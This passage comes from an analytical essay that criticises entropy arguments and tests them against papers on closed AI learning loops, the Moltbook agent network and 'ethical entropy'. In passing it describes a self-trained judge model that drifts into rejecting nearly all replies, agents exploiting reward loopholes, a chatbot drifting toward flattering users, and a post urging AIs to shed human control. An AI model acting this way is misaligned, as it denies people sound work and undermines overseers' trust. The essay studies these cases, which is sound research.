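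Daniel Styer had earlier assumed that each organism is a thousand times more improbable than its ancestor a century before. Bunn thinks this is far too low. Just assembling the proteins of one bacterium from loose amino acids would require a factor of about 10²⁵ per century, even if it took the whole four billion years of evolution. So that no creationist could say he underestimates the fall in entropy, he assumes that every atom in every living thing starts as part of a gas and ends in one exact quantum state, with no entropy. He also allows for a hundred times as much living matter as the estimated mass of carbon in it. The total fall in entropy is then at most 10⁴⁴k, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ joules per kelvin. Sunlight makes up for that in about 40 days. *Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (2010) adds that the fall is also many orders of magnitude smaller than the one caused by the difference between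 day and night temperatures.

The second law permits evolution, but these figures do not explain how life evolved. Sunlight also falls on bare rock and only warms it. Biologists have to supply the mechanism for evolution.

In *Entropy: A New World View* (1980), Jeremy Rifkin and Ted Howard applied the second law of thermodynamics to industrial society. They argued that technological nations are using up fossil fuels and other resources at a growing rate, and that this will destroy civilisation unless they turn to sustainable energy. The second law is a poor argument for this advice, though the advice may be good, because a society that ran entirely on solar panels would produce entropy too. The Earth also absorbs some 6,000 times as much energy from the sun as humanity uses. Oil runs short because people burn in a few centuries what took many millions of years to form, and the second law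 sets neither rate.

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wrote an afterword to that book, made a more careful argument. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he objected to treating production as a circular flow of goods and money that needs nothing from nature. He was right that physics limits an economy. A power station that makes steam at 800 kelvin and has cooling water at 300 kelvin can't turn more than 62.5% of the heat into work, however much anyone is willing to pay.

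Georgescu-Roegen later proposed a further law, for matter. Because things rust and wear and their fragments scatter, he concluded that a closed system cannot keep doing work at a constant rate forever, and that complete recycling is impossible. The Earth is very nearly a closed system, since it exchanges plenty of energy with space but hardly any matter. He proposed the new law because he saw that the second law, which applies to isolated systems, would not give him the conclusion he wanted.

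Physicists have not accepted Georgescu-Roegen's claim that complete recycling is impossible. Extracting one mole of a substance that makes up a fraction x of a dilute mixture takes at least RT ln(1/x) of work, where R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. For copper at one part per million and room temperature, this is about 34 kilojoules a mole, or 0.54 megajoules a kilogram, roughly the energy in a tablespoon of petrol. Robert Ayres, a physicist turned economist, and other critics have therefore argued that everything could be recycled with enough energy from outside. Georgescu-Roegen's defenders reply that this minimum applies only to an ideal process that runs infinitely slowly. Real recycling needs far more energy, and the recycling plants themselves wear out. That seems right about the rubber dust from car tyres, which nobody will collect. But this defence reduces the claim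 from a law of nature to an estimate of the energy and equipment that recycling needs, which better technology can change.

In 2025 Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, compared the billions going into superintelligence to a 1920s car industry that promises a car that needs no fuel. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* he calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion", though a footnote limits the claim to a "superintelligence singularity".

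The second law rules out the car because it has no source of energy. AI companies, by contrast, buy enormous amounts of electricity, as well as new data. As Lawrence mentions, a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat when it erases information. This heat is not the obstacle, because at room temperature the limit would allow a 100-megawatt data centre to erase more than 10²⁸ bits a second, vastly more than any such centre does.

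Lawrence is developing something better than the car, a mathematical "inaccessible game" in which a system is cut off from outside observers. In it he derives a form of entropy production and a link between energy and information. This answers the first two of the four questions, because isolation is one of the game's assumptions. But nobody has shown that a self-improving AI system satisfies those assumptions, and Lawrence himself writes that the work is "clearly still a long way from its destination". He may yet find a limit on what a system can learn without outside information, though his mathematics so far falls well short of justifying his confidence about superintelligence.

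### Treating disorder as a measured quantity

Another weakness of the creationist argument is that it relies on the popular idea that entropy is disorder. Organisms look orderly, so people assume their entropy must have fallen a great deal. *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living* (2017) calls the identification of entropy with disorder "totally unfounded". That is a little strong, because the word "disorder" does give beginners a rough picture of a spreading gas, but it can't replace a calculation. For example, when a shaken salad dressing is left to stand, the oil and vinegar separate into two neat layers, yet total entropy rises.

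Shannon's entropy is easy to misuse in a similar way, because one can calculate it for almost anything. By the 1950s people were applying information theory to so many subjects that Shannon published a warning, "The Bandwagon" (1956). He complained that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*, 2016), and added that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He did not rule out such uses, but he thought they required slow work with hypotheses and experiments, not just borrowed vocabulary. His colleague John Pierce recalled in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that many early writers on the subject had not really understood it.

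The sociologist Kenneth Bailey developed a theory of "social entropy" in 1990, and writers on the subject have treated the distribution of wealth or of homes as the counterpart of a gas's entropy. Entropy is a reasonable way to describe segregation. Suppose a city has four districts. If a minority group's members live in equal numbers in each, the entropy of their distribution is 2 bits. If 70% live in one district and 10% in each of the others, it is 1.36 bits. Economists do something similar with the Theil index of inequality, which subtracts the entropy of people's shares of income from its value when all shares are equal.

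However, no known law makes such an entropy rise. It can fall when people move towards neighbours who resemble them. Income inequality in the United States fell in the middle of the twentieth century and rose again after about 1980, so the entropy of income shares went up and then down. It would also be odd to call the high-entropy city disordered just because the group is evenly spread. The same caution applies to "ethical entropy", which Fadli proposes as a measure of misalignment in AI systems.

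### Turning a tendency into a value

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. Its founders say that physics supports their position. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, gives the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who has studied how matter driven by an outside source of energy may come to absorb and dissipate more of it, which England calls dissipative adaptation. Jezos infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. He sees life, intelligence and capitalism as ways of doing this. He concludes that we should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, leave the use of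 new technology to markets, and have no particular allegiance to biological life. He also holds that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on an internet forum, checks this against England's derivation and finds no mistake in the derivation. But the derivation applies only to a system that is in contact with a heat bath and driven by an outside force, such as a dish of bacteria that is kept warm and shaken. It applies to the Earth, which is driven by the sun, but not to the universe as a whole, because nothing we know of supplies the universe with energy from outside.

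Even where England's result applies, dissipation is only one of four terms that decide which of two outcomes is more likely. The others depend on how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse, and how much the dissipation varies from one path to another. The outcome that dissipates more is favoured if the other terms are equal, but they usually aren't. A patch of ground with a tree on it turns about as much sunlight into heat as the same patch without one. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the sun, so it takes in roughly as much sunlight, yet it has no life. This is also a problem for the recent paper *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, if its title means that the law by itself accounts for evolution.

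Civilisation would also be a poor way to pursue entropy production if that were the goal. The forum essay cites a 2010 estimate by Egan and Lineweaver in which supermassive black holes hold about 25 orders of magnitude more entropy than all the stars. By the essay's calculation, dropping a supply of nutrients into any realistic black hole would produce more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, however long they multiplied. An accelerationist could reply that the aim is intelligence and that entropy is a by-product, but the argument would then no longer rest on thermodynamics.

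Jezos also cites Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and concludes that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. Fitness in Fisher's theorem is reproductive success. A virus that spreads faster is fitter, but that is not a reason to help it spread. If firms multiply by defrauding their customers, an analogous theorem about markets would predict more fraud.

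Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what people should do. A reader's comment under Jezos's notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nutrients and still be wrong to refuse treatment. The forum essay makes a related point about choice: someone who falls out of an aeroplane does not get to decide whether to obey gravity. A movement to bring about ever smarter civilisations would be unnecessary if physics made them inevitable. If it does not, accelerationists have to explain why those civilisations would be good, and for whom, which neither England's equation nor the second law addresses.

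## What counts as a closed learning system

The second law rules out a fall in entropy only for an isolated system. Arguments that alignment must fall depend on a similar condition, which their proponents usually state by calling the learning system "closed". Wang and colleagues argue that a closed society of AI agents cannot both keep learning and stay safe. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability, given good feedback, broad experience and enough computing power. Both could be right, because they use "closed" differently and draw the boundary of the system in different places.

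### The isolation condition

Wang and colleagues describe a group of AI models that change in rounds. The models' parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave, together make up the state Θₜ at round t. The models generate outputs, may discard some by a rule that depends only on Θₜ, and train on the rest, which produces Θₜ₊₁. The system is isolated if

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ),

where π* is again the distribution of outputs that a fully aligned system would produce. So if we already know the models' present state, finding out what people want would not help us predict the next one.

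The condition makes sense only if π* could have been different. If π* is one fixed distribution, conditioning on it changes nothing, and every system would count as isolated. Suppose instead that people might want a chatbot either to give medical advice or to refuse, and that its present state is the same in both cases. If it retrains only on conversations with copies of itself, the probability of each possible next state is also the same in both cases, and the loop is closed. If users' ratings affect the training, the probabilities differ and the loop is open.

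A closed loop may start with a great deal of information about what people want. If engineers train a model on human feedback for years and then let it learn on its own, the loop is closed only from that point on.

### Labour, data and energy

Wang and colleagues also describe isolation as learning without human annotation, and their thermodynamic language suggests that it means learning without energy input. The condition they define differs from both of these, and from learning without new data.

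The amount of human labour in a learning loop doesn't determine whether the loop is closed. A program that runs generated code to see whether it works needs no human labour, but it supplies information the model may lack. If a company hired a thousand people to approve whichever answers the model itself rated highest, the loop would still be closed. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a similar distinction between autonomy and what they call endogenisation, in which a loop's training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models. An AI scientist that read instruments and ran its own experiments might need hardly any people, but its experiments could still show that it was wrong.

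A loop can also stay closed while taking in new data, if the data are unrelated to the standard, such as the output of a hardware random number generator. A loop can be open without new data if every round includes some examples from an old archive of human answers, since the archive may contain things the model never learned or has since lost.

Every training loop runs on electricity, so none is isolated in the physicist's sense. But the electricity is the same whatever people want from the model. Wang and colleagues write that safety constraints need "continuous external energy input (i.e., human oversight)". Oversight helps because of the information it provides, though, and a reviewer uses about as much energy to type a wrong verdict as a right one.

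### When a signal opens the loop

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, measure how much an outside signal contributes. Let X be the target, meaning the task or standard that the model should meet, and let Z be the model's present state. Let S be a signal that affects which outputs the loop keeps or reinforces. The conditional mutual information I(X;S|Z) is how much S would reveal about X to someone who already knew Z. The loop is open if this is more than zero, and in each round

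I(X; Z next) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z).

The model's next state depends on X only through its current state Z and the signal S. Processing data cannot add information about its source (the data processing inequality), so the next state contains no more information about X than Z and S do together. That total is the information in Z plus whatever S adds to it. Without a signal, S adds nothing, so the model's information about X cannot increase.

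For example, suppose that what people want, X, consists of the answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely for each, so that X contains 10 bits. The model's state Z settles four of the questions. A set of written rules S settles five, including two that Z already settles. Then I(X;Z) is 4 bits and I(X;S|Z) is 3, so the next state can carry at most 7 bits, and it will carry less if the training works badly. Once the model has learned all the rules, its information stays at 7 bits however long the loop runs, and the other three questions stay unsettled. If later training makes the model lose an answer that the rules contain, the loop can recover it, because the rules again add a bit.

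Li and colleagues also require the signal to be stable, and describe a case where it was not. They trained a judge model to decide whether a chatbot's replies met users' requirements, such as being concise or following a certain format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to check them against, and they trained it each round on its previous verdicts. It accepted fewer replies every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies stayed the same. Its criticisms looked plausible each time, so the trend would have been hard to notice from any single round.

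Li and colleagues' inequality implies that the judge's information about the requirements could not rise. They think it also predicts that the judge would become stricter, but that is too strong. Verdicts contain no information if the judge rejects everything or if it accepts everything, because in either case they don't depend on the reply. Something else must explain why this judge became stricter, perhaps a slight initial lean towards criticism that each round strengthened.

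Another cited example is a system at Anthropic in which one agent proposes work and a separate, fixed agent evaluates it. The system did much better than a single agent doing both jobs. This is good evidence for using a separate evaluator, but it doesn't show that one that kept changing would have done worse.

### A shrinking share of outside data

One might expect that outside data must keep some minimum share of each round to go on correcting a model. Zenil and colleagues show that it need not. In their model P is a fixed reference distribution, which we can take to be π*, and Qₜ is the model's distribution after t rounds. Each round mixes in a share αₜ of P:

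Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Subtracting P from both sides gives Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P). Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − αₜ, so the final error is the initial error times the product of these factors, Π(1 − αₜ).

Suppose 21% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, compared with 1% in the reference distribution, so the error is 20 percentage points. If the share of reference data is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the error is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and falls to 10 points, then 6.7, then 5. Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so after 99 rounds the error is 1/100 of its original size, or 0.2 points. It keeps shrinking towards zero, even though reference data makes up only 1% of the 99th round and less of every later one.

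If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the error falls to 15 points, then 13.3, then 12.5. After 99 rounds it is 10.1 points, and it never falls below 10, so half of the initial error remains. These shares shrink so fast that their sum over infinitely many rounds is less than two-thirds of one round's data, whereas the sum of the shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. As long as no round consists entirely of reference data, the error approaches zero exactly when the sum of the shares grows without limit.

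Both loops are open in every round, so we cannot tell how much of the error a loop will remove just from knowing that it is open. If the share is zero in every round, the loop is closed and the error stays at 20 points, because the model copies itself perfectly.

Real training uses finite samples, which add random errors. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes if the *number* of outside examples in each round also grows without limit. For example, if the rounds contain 4, 9, 16 and so on examples, up to 10,000 in the 99th, and the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the number of outside examples grows from 2 in the first round to 100 in the 99th. The reference data must also reflect what people want, because the loop will converge on whatever P the engineers use.

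### Self-play and proof checkers

A chess program that learns by playing against itself may never see a human game, but what it learns still depends on the rules. If the rules were those of losing chess, in which a player wins by getting rid of all his pieces, the same program in the same state would learn to play differently. Its learning loop is therefore open with respect to winning at chess. Zenil and colleagues also consider the loop open, because the rules and the win condition stay fixed outside the program's own play. But people may also want an opponent who is patient with beginners. Nothing in the training depends on that, so the same loop is closed with respect to patience.

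Proof checkers are a similar case. Lean, for example, is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, whatever confidence the model that wrote it assigned to it. Schaul imagines a system that contains an agent, a checker such as Lean, a list of conjectures and a growing stock of smaller results. In this scenario, the agent earns a point for each newly verified proof and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

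Schaul calls this system closed because nothing enters or leaves it after the start. Li and colleagues would call it open because they draw the boundary around the model and count the checker as an external signal. They use the word "closed" differently but do not disagree about how the system would behave. Schaul's optimism about closed systems therefore doesn't contradict a result about loops without such a checker.

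The Riemann hypothesis is no longer a hypothetical example, because the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved it in November 2026 in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians then verified the proof with several checkers. A system that includes a mathematician is not closed in Schaul's sense, but the proof illustrates how little a checker's result depends on human labour, since no one will read all 17 million lines.

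The bound is difficult to apply to these cases. The rules of chess are short, and a chess program can contain them from the start. With unlimited computing power, it could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. In Shannon's sense, the results of the games therefore add no information about the best moves, yet the program improves. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise this puzzle about AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play without human data. They answer that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity.

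Zenil and colleagues illustrate the same point with a prize hidden in one of eight closed boxes, so that finding it takes 3 bits of information. Someone who can open one box gains 0.54 bits on average, someone who can open four gains 2, and someone who can open seven gains all 3. The contents of the boxes never change. So a loop that is closed in Shannon's sense can still get much better at a task if the standard follows from something the system already contains.

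Such gains are not automatic. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured epiplexity while language models set themselves tasks and learned to solve them. Epiplexity fluctuated dramatically over successive rounds instead of rising steadily.

### A frozen constitution

Some developers have a model judge its own outputs against a constitution, a written list of principles that stays fixed during training. Whether this loop is closed depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the model's parameters, the loop is open, because people who wanted something else would have written a different text, and the same model would have learned different behaviour from it. If the state also includes the text, the loop is closed, but the information in the text is not lost because nobody alters it. In either case, the model can learn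 no more about what people want than its starting parameters and the text together contain. In the example of the ten questions, that limit was 7 bits.

A text also needs someone or something to apply it. If the current model applies it, the model's interpretation of "be concise" can change from round to round while the words stay the same, and Li and colleagues would then no longer count the judgements as fully external. Developers can prevent this by freezing the judge as well. However, Schaul warns that a judge trained once on stored human preferences becomes exploitable. Such a judge remains external but can become less useful as the model changes, because the model may produce outputs unlike any that the judge learned from, and some of these may score highly although people would dislike them.

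### How closed was Moltbook?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and resembles the discussion site Reddit. Wang and colleagues call it "a representative closed multi-agent ecosystem" and use it to support their theory. One of their examples is Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans that many agents joined. They attribute it to the absence of human feedback.

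Moltbook does not fit the paper's own definition of a closed learning system very well, because in that definition each round trains the models on the group's outputs. Moltbook's agents mostly use language models that AI companies run, and posting a message doesn't retrain those models. It only changes what the agents read and what they keep in their memory files.

People also influence the agents. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, point out that human-written files specify each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The security company Wiz found 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that people could post while posing as agents. One of the company's researchers wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that Moltbook had no way of telling an AI from "a human with a script".

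In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity was directed by people. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggest an agent acting alone. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while a burst of posts followed by a day's silence gives well over 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and were classed as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and were classed as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The first account to post about Crustafarianism was among the irregular ones.

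These percentages are rough because crashes and slow servers can also make an agent's timing irregular. Ning Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts posting were irregular, which Ning Li takes to mean that people came back first. But in the same paper, Ning Li attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next few days to scheduled agents resuming before their human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, concludes that one cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

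We can decide whether Moltbook was closed without knowing the exact share, because an agent that posts on a perfect schedule may still be following instructions its owner wrote a week earlier. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts, using 43 measures of topics, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had given the agent no public description. *Form Without Function* (2026) instead concludes that the owner's identity has no measurable effect. But it also found that 71.1% of the owners' accounts had only a default picture and no description, which left little to compare. Luo and colleagues' study is the better test because it used the owners' own writing.

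Some of the human influence was harmful. Wang and colleagues' example of agents flattering one another into extreme views begins with a post in which an account called WinWard urged AIs to throw off human control. Ning Li lists an account of the same name among four that together wrote about a third of the comments in an early sample, often within seconds of one another. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four. If so, a person started the exchange that Wang and colleagues blame on the absence of people.

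In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) call deployments like Moltbook "semi-open", which seems fair. They surveyed 53 owners of unusually distinctive agents and found that 50 had changed their agent's setup and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. They also measured how varied each agent's posts were, on a scale where identical posts score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.89. A typical agent scored about 0.5, and the score fell by 0.013 a week over the first four weeks. About a third of the agents they followed for at least that long did not become any less varied in their posts. Since the decline in variety happened while owners were steering their agents, it cannot show what isolation does to a learning system.

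## Whether misalignment can be measured as entropy

A second law for alignment needs a quantity that moves in one direction, as entropy does in a gas. Several recent papers use some form of entropy. The most detailed, Fadli's *The Second Law of Intelligence*, offers a definition, a theorem, a threshold and a simulation.

### Spread and error

Fadli begins with a list of goals that an AI system might be pursuing. From the system's behaviour, an observer infers a probability p(g) for each goal g. The system's "ethical entropy" is the Shannon entropy of those probabilities,

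S = −Σ p(g) ln p(g).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. S is zero if the system is certain to pursue one particular goal, and ln n if it is equally likely to pursue any of n goals.

The formula has no term for which goal people intended. Fadli writes that S = 0 represents perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one", and the whole proposal depends on that condition. Suppose a hospital's chatbot is meant to inform patients, but may also try to please them or keep them talking. Here are three successive versions of the chatbot.

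| Version | Inform | Please | Keep talking | S (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The chatbot gets worse with each version, but S falls to the score a perfect system would get. If engineers repaired version 3 so that it informed patients half the time, S would rise to 0.69.

Some real systems have a consistent wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. An agent that does this every time has an S of about zero.

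S measures how spread out a system's goals are, and spread is only one part of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, its consistent tendency towards a wrong answer, and variance, its inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 10% on every attempt has an error of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, all of it bias. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% on half its attempts and 10% on the rest has an average error of 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance. S resembles the variance. It can't measure bias because it includes no target, and bias, as Hägele and colleagues point out, is defined only relative to a target.

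They also pooled the answers that OpenAI's o4-mini gave to difficult science questions, in groups of up to 32 attempts. Larger groups gave more consistent answers, with variance falling in inverse proportion to group size, but the model's systematic error, or bias, did not change.

### The theorem

Fadli's theorem concerns systems that learn by stochastic gradient descent, which changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a numerical score of the model's errors. Each step is somewhat noisy because it uses a random batch of data. According to the theorem, S never falls without persistent corrective feedback.

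To show this, Fadli splits the change in S into a part due to the gradient and a part due to noise, describes the noise part as always positive on average, and arrives at

dS/dt = σ − γ.

Here γ is the rate of corrective "alignment work" and σ is the rate at which entropy arises by itself. If γ is zero, S cannot fall, but only because the equation requires σ to be at least zero. Fadli leaves the full derivation to supplementary material, but no derivation could show that σ is at least zero in general, since both parts can be negative.

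Noise can lower S. If a system is equally likely to pursue either of two goals, S is at its maximum of 0.693. Suppose a noisy step moves the probabilities to 60% and 40%, in favour of one goal or the other at random. S falls to 0.673 in either case. The entropy of the average across many copies of the system does not fall, because each goal is still equally likely overall, but Fadli defines S for a single system. From other starting points, such as a firm commitment to one goal, this kind of noise can raise S.

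The sign of the gradient part depends on what the training rewards. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, rewarding the common answer until it reaches 90% lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.33 nats. Rewarding the rare one until it reaches 40% raises the entropy to 0.67. *RiskPO* (2025) states the general condition for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Entropy falls if the outputs that earn more than expected are mostly ones the model already favours, and rises if they are mostly ones it seldom gives. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why the popular training algorithm GRPO makes entropy collapse while DAPO and GSPO tend to preserve it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) also finds that some updates lower entropy and others raise it.

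These papers measure the entropy of a model's outputs, not its goals, so they do not show that ethical entropy falls in practice. But Fadli's argument does not depend on anything specific to goals. If it worked, it would also apply to outputs and rule out the entropy collapse that these researchers are trying to prevent.

Fadli counts training on an imperfect reward, under the name of specification gaming, among the causes of rising S. A defender therefore can't exempt such training from the theorem by calling reward a kind of corrective feedback. It is also doubtful that specification gaming raises S, because an agent that finds a loophole in its reward and exploits it at every opportunity has become more single-minded, which lowers its S.

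Entropy is also hard to predict from theory in real training runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared actual changes in entropy with those implied by a condition like the one in *RiskPO*, and found generally weak correlations. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the training used a different optimiser. Fadli's theorem also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent.

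### The threshold and the simulation

Fadli next derives the least alignment work that will keep a system stable,

γ_crit = (λ/2) ln N,

where N is the number of parameters. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. For 7 billion parameters, ln N is 22.67, so with λ = 1.2 the threshold is 0.6 × 22.67, or 13.6. Doubling the number of parameters adds only 0.4, and Fadli takes this slow growth as a reason for optimism.

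The arithmetic is right, but the formula leaves out the learning rate, the amount of noise and the quality of the reward. If the learning rate is zero, the model never changes and needs no correction, yet the formula still gives a threshold of 13.6.

The threshold also conflicts with Fadli's own equation, which requires only that γ match σ. In the simulation, S rises from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats over 10,000 steps of 0.01 time units each. That is a rise of 1.37 nats in 100 time units, so σ averages about 0.014. Alignment work of 0.014 would cancel this rise, but the threshold is roughly a thousand times as high.

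Fadli presents the simulation as strong empirical confirmation of the theory. The simulation solved the equation dS/dt = σ − γ numerically, with constants meant to suit a model of 7 billion parameters, and did not involve training a language model. In 20 runs γ was zero and S rose on average, as the equation guarantees. In 20 more γ was 20.4, one and a half times the threshold, and S went to zero, which the equation also guarantees.

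In further runs, Fadli switched off one source of entropy at a time. S rose from 0.32 nats to 1.12 with noise alone and to 0.89 with specification gaming alone. With both, it reached 1.69, which Fadli suggests is evidence of a "synergistic interaction". But the separate rises of 0.80 and 0.57 add up to 1.37, exactly the combined rise, because the program's equation adds the two terms.

Fadli acknowledges that the theorem assumes a smooth loss and well-behaved noise, that the dependence on ln N needs a more rigorous justification, and that the theory may not apply to systems that do not learn by gradient descent. Fadli calls the simulation a simplified abstraction and says that future work should measure real language models. Fadli also grants that the claim of "statistical inevitability" needs qualifying because provably aligned systems may be possible, which is a large concession for a claim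 presented as a law.

### Ethical entropy in language models

A month later Fadli applied the measure to real models. A classifier sorted their responses into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, proper refusal, improper refusal, and irrelevant. Fadli collected 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and calculated S for each prompt. The less aligned "base" models averaged 0.70 nats and the versions tuned to follow instructions averaged 0.12. (For Claude and Gemini, whose base models are not public, Fadli used earlier products instead.)

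Tuning may well have made the models more consistent, but two of the five categories are aligned. A model that gives a good answer to a delicate question half the time and properly declines the other half has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69, about the same as the average base model, while one that always gives the misaligned answer has an entropy of zero. The share of aligned responses would have been a much better measure of alignment, and it could have been calculated from the labels the classifier had already given every response.

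The evidence of drift is even weaker. Fadli simulated 1,000 steps of interaction, assuming that base models produce entropy at a constant rate, and reports a rate of about 0.013 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps that would add up to 13 nats, but the entropy of five categories cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. Talking to a model also doesn't normally change its parameters, so a theorem about gradient descent would not explain the drift even if it were real.

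### An engineering trend

Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, makes the more modest claim that disorder in groups of AI agents that work together for long periods grows as S(t) = S₀e^(αt), where S₀ is the initial disorder and α sets the rate of growth. Liu calls this an "Engineering Principle, not a Physical Law" and describes a trend that outside constraints can suppress. Liu can support this claim without a theorem, but only if disorder can be measured.

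Liu describes S as a composite of several kinds of disorder. It is not the entropy of any probability distribution, and Liu approximates it with a "trust margin", a score from 0 to 1. Six of the score's ingredients come from system records, such as the share of tool calls that succeed, and the model rates itself on the other five, such as logical consistency. A model whose judgement has drifted may not rate itself accurately. The exponential is also a poor fit for a score with an upper limit. If disorder is one minus the trust margin, starts at 0.1 and grows with α = 0.1, it reaches its maximum of 1 after about 23 units of time, while the exponential keeps growing.

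Some of Liu's observations are still useful. In about 100,000 trials, messages between agents silently failed to arrive 69–98% of the time, but almost never did so when the agents had to confirm receipt. Over 33.6 days, a database grew from about 10 megabytes to 762 megabytes. These are ordinary faults that an engineer could fix without using the concept of entropy.

### Low entropy as both safety and collapse

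Wang and colleagues have a different problem. They equate safety with low entropy, but they also use low entropy to describe two of the failures they report from Moltbook. In one, an agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly posting the same bland compliment, which they call "perfect order (infinite repetition)". In the other, a compressed machine language drifts towards "a state of minimum entropy". If low entropy meant safety, both would be improvements. In a single discussion of repetition, they say that a system needs both outside "entropy injection" and "neg-entropy".

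Their remedies also conflict. One uses an outside checker to remove "high-entropy samples" from the training data, while another keeps entropy up by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's less likely outputs more common. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56 nats. That increase is the same whether the rarer answer is a good alternative or a harmful one. In the first case the model gains some useful variety, and in the second it gives the harmful answer two and a half times as often.

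Low entropy also doesn't make a model's writing more human. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the entropy per word of American English at about 0.72 for writing and 1.26 for speech. The language models it tested scored between 0.57 and 0.62, so their entropy would have to rise to match people's.

Wang and colleagues' mathematics is sounder than their vocabulary. They measure misalignment by the divergence D(π*||P) and define the system's own entropy separately. With a reference distribution, the two remedies no longer conflict, because one can remove harmful outputs while keeping a variety of good ones.

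### Divergence from a reference

In the hospital example, if π* puts all its weight on informing patients, D(π*||P) is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the chatbot tries to inform them. This is 0.69 for version 1, 2.30 for version 2 and infinity for version 3, so this time the measure rises as the chatbot gets worse.

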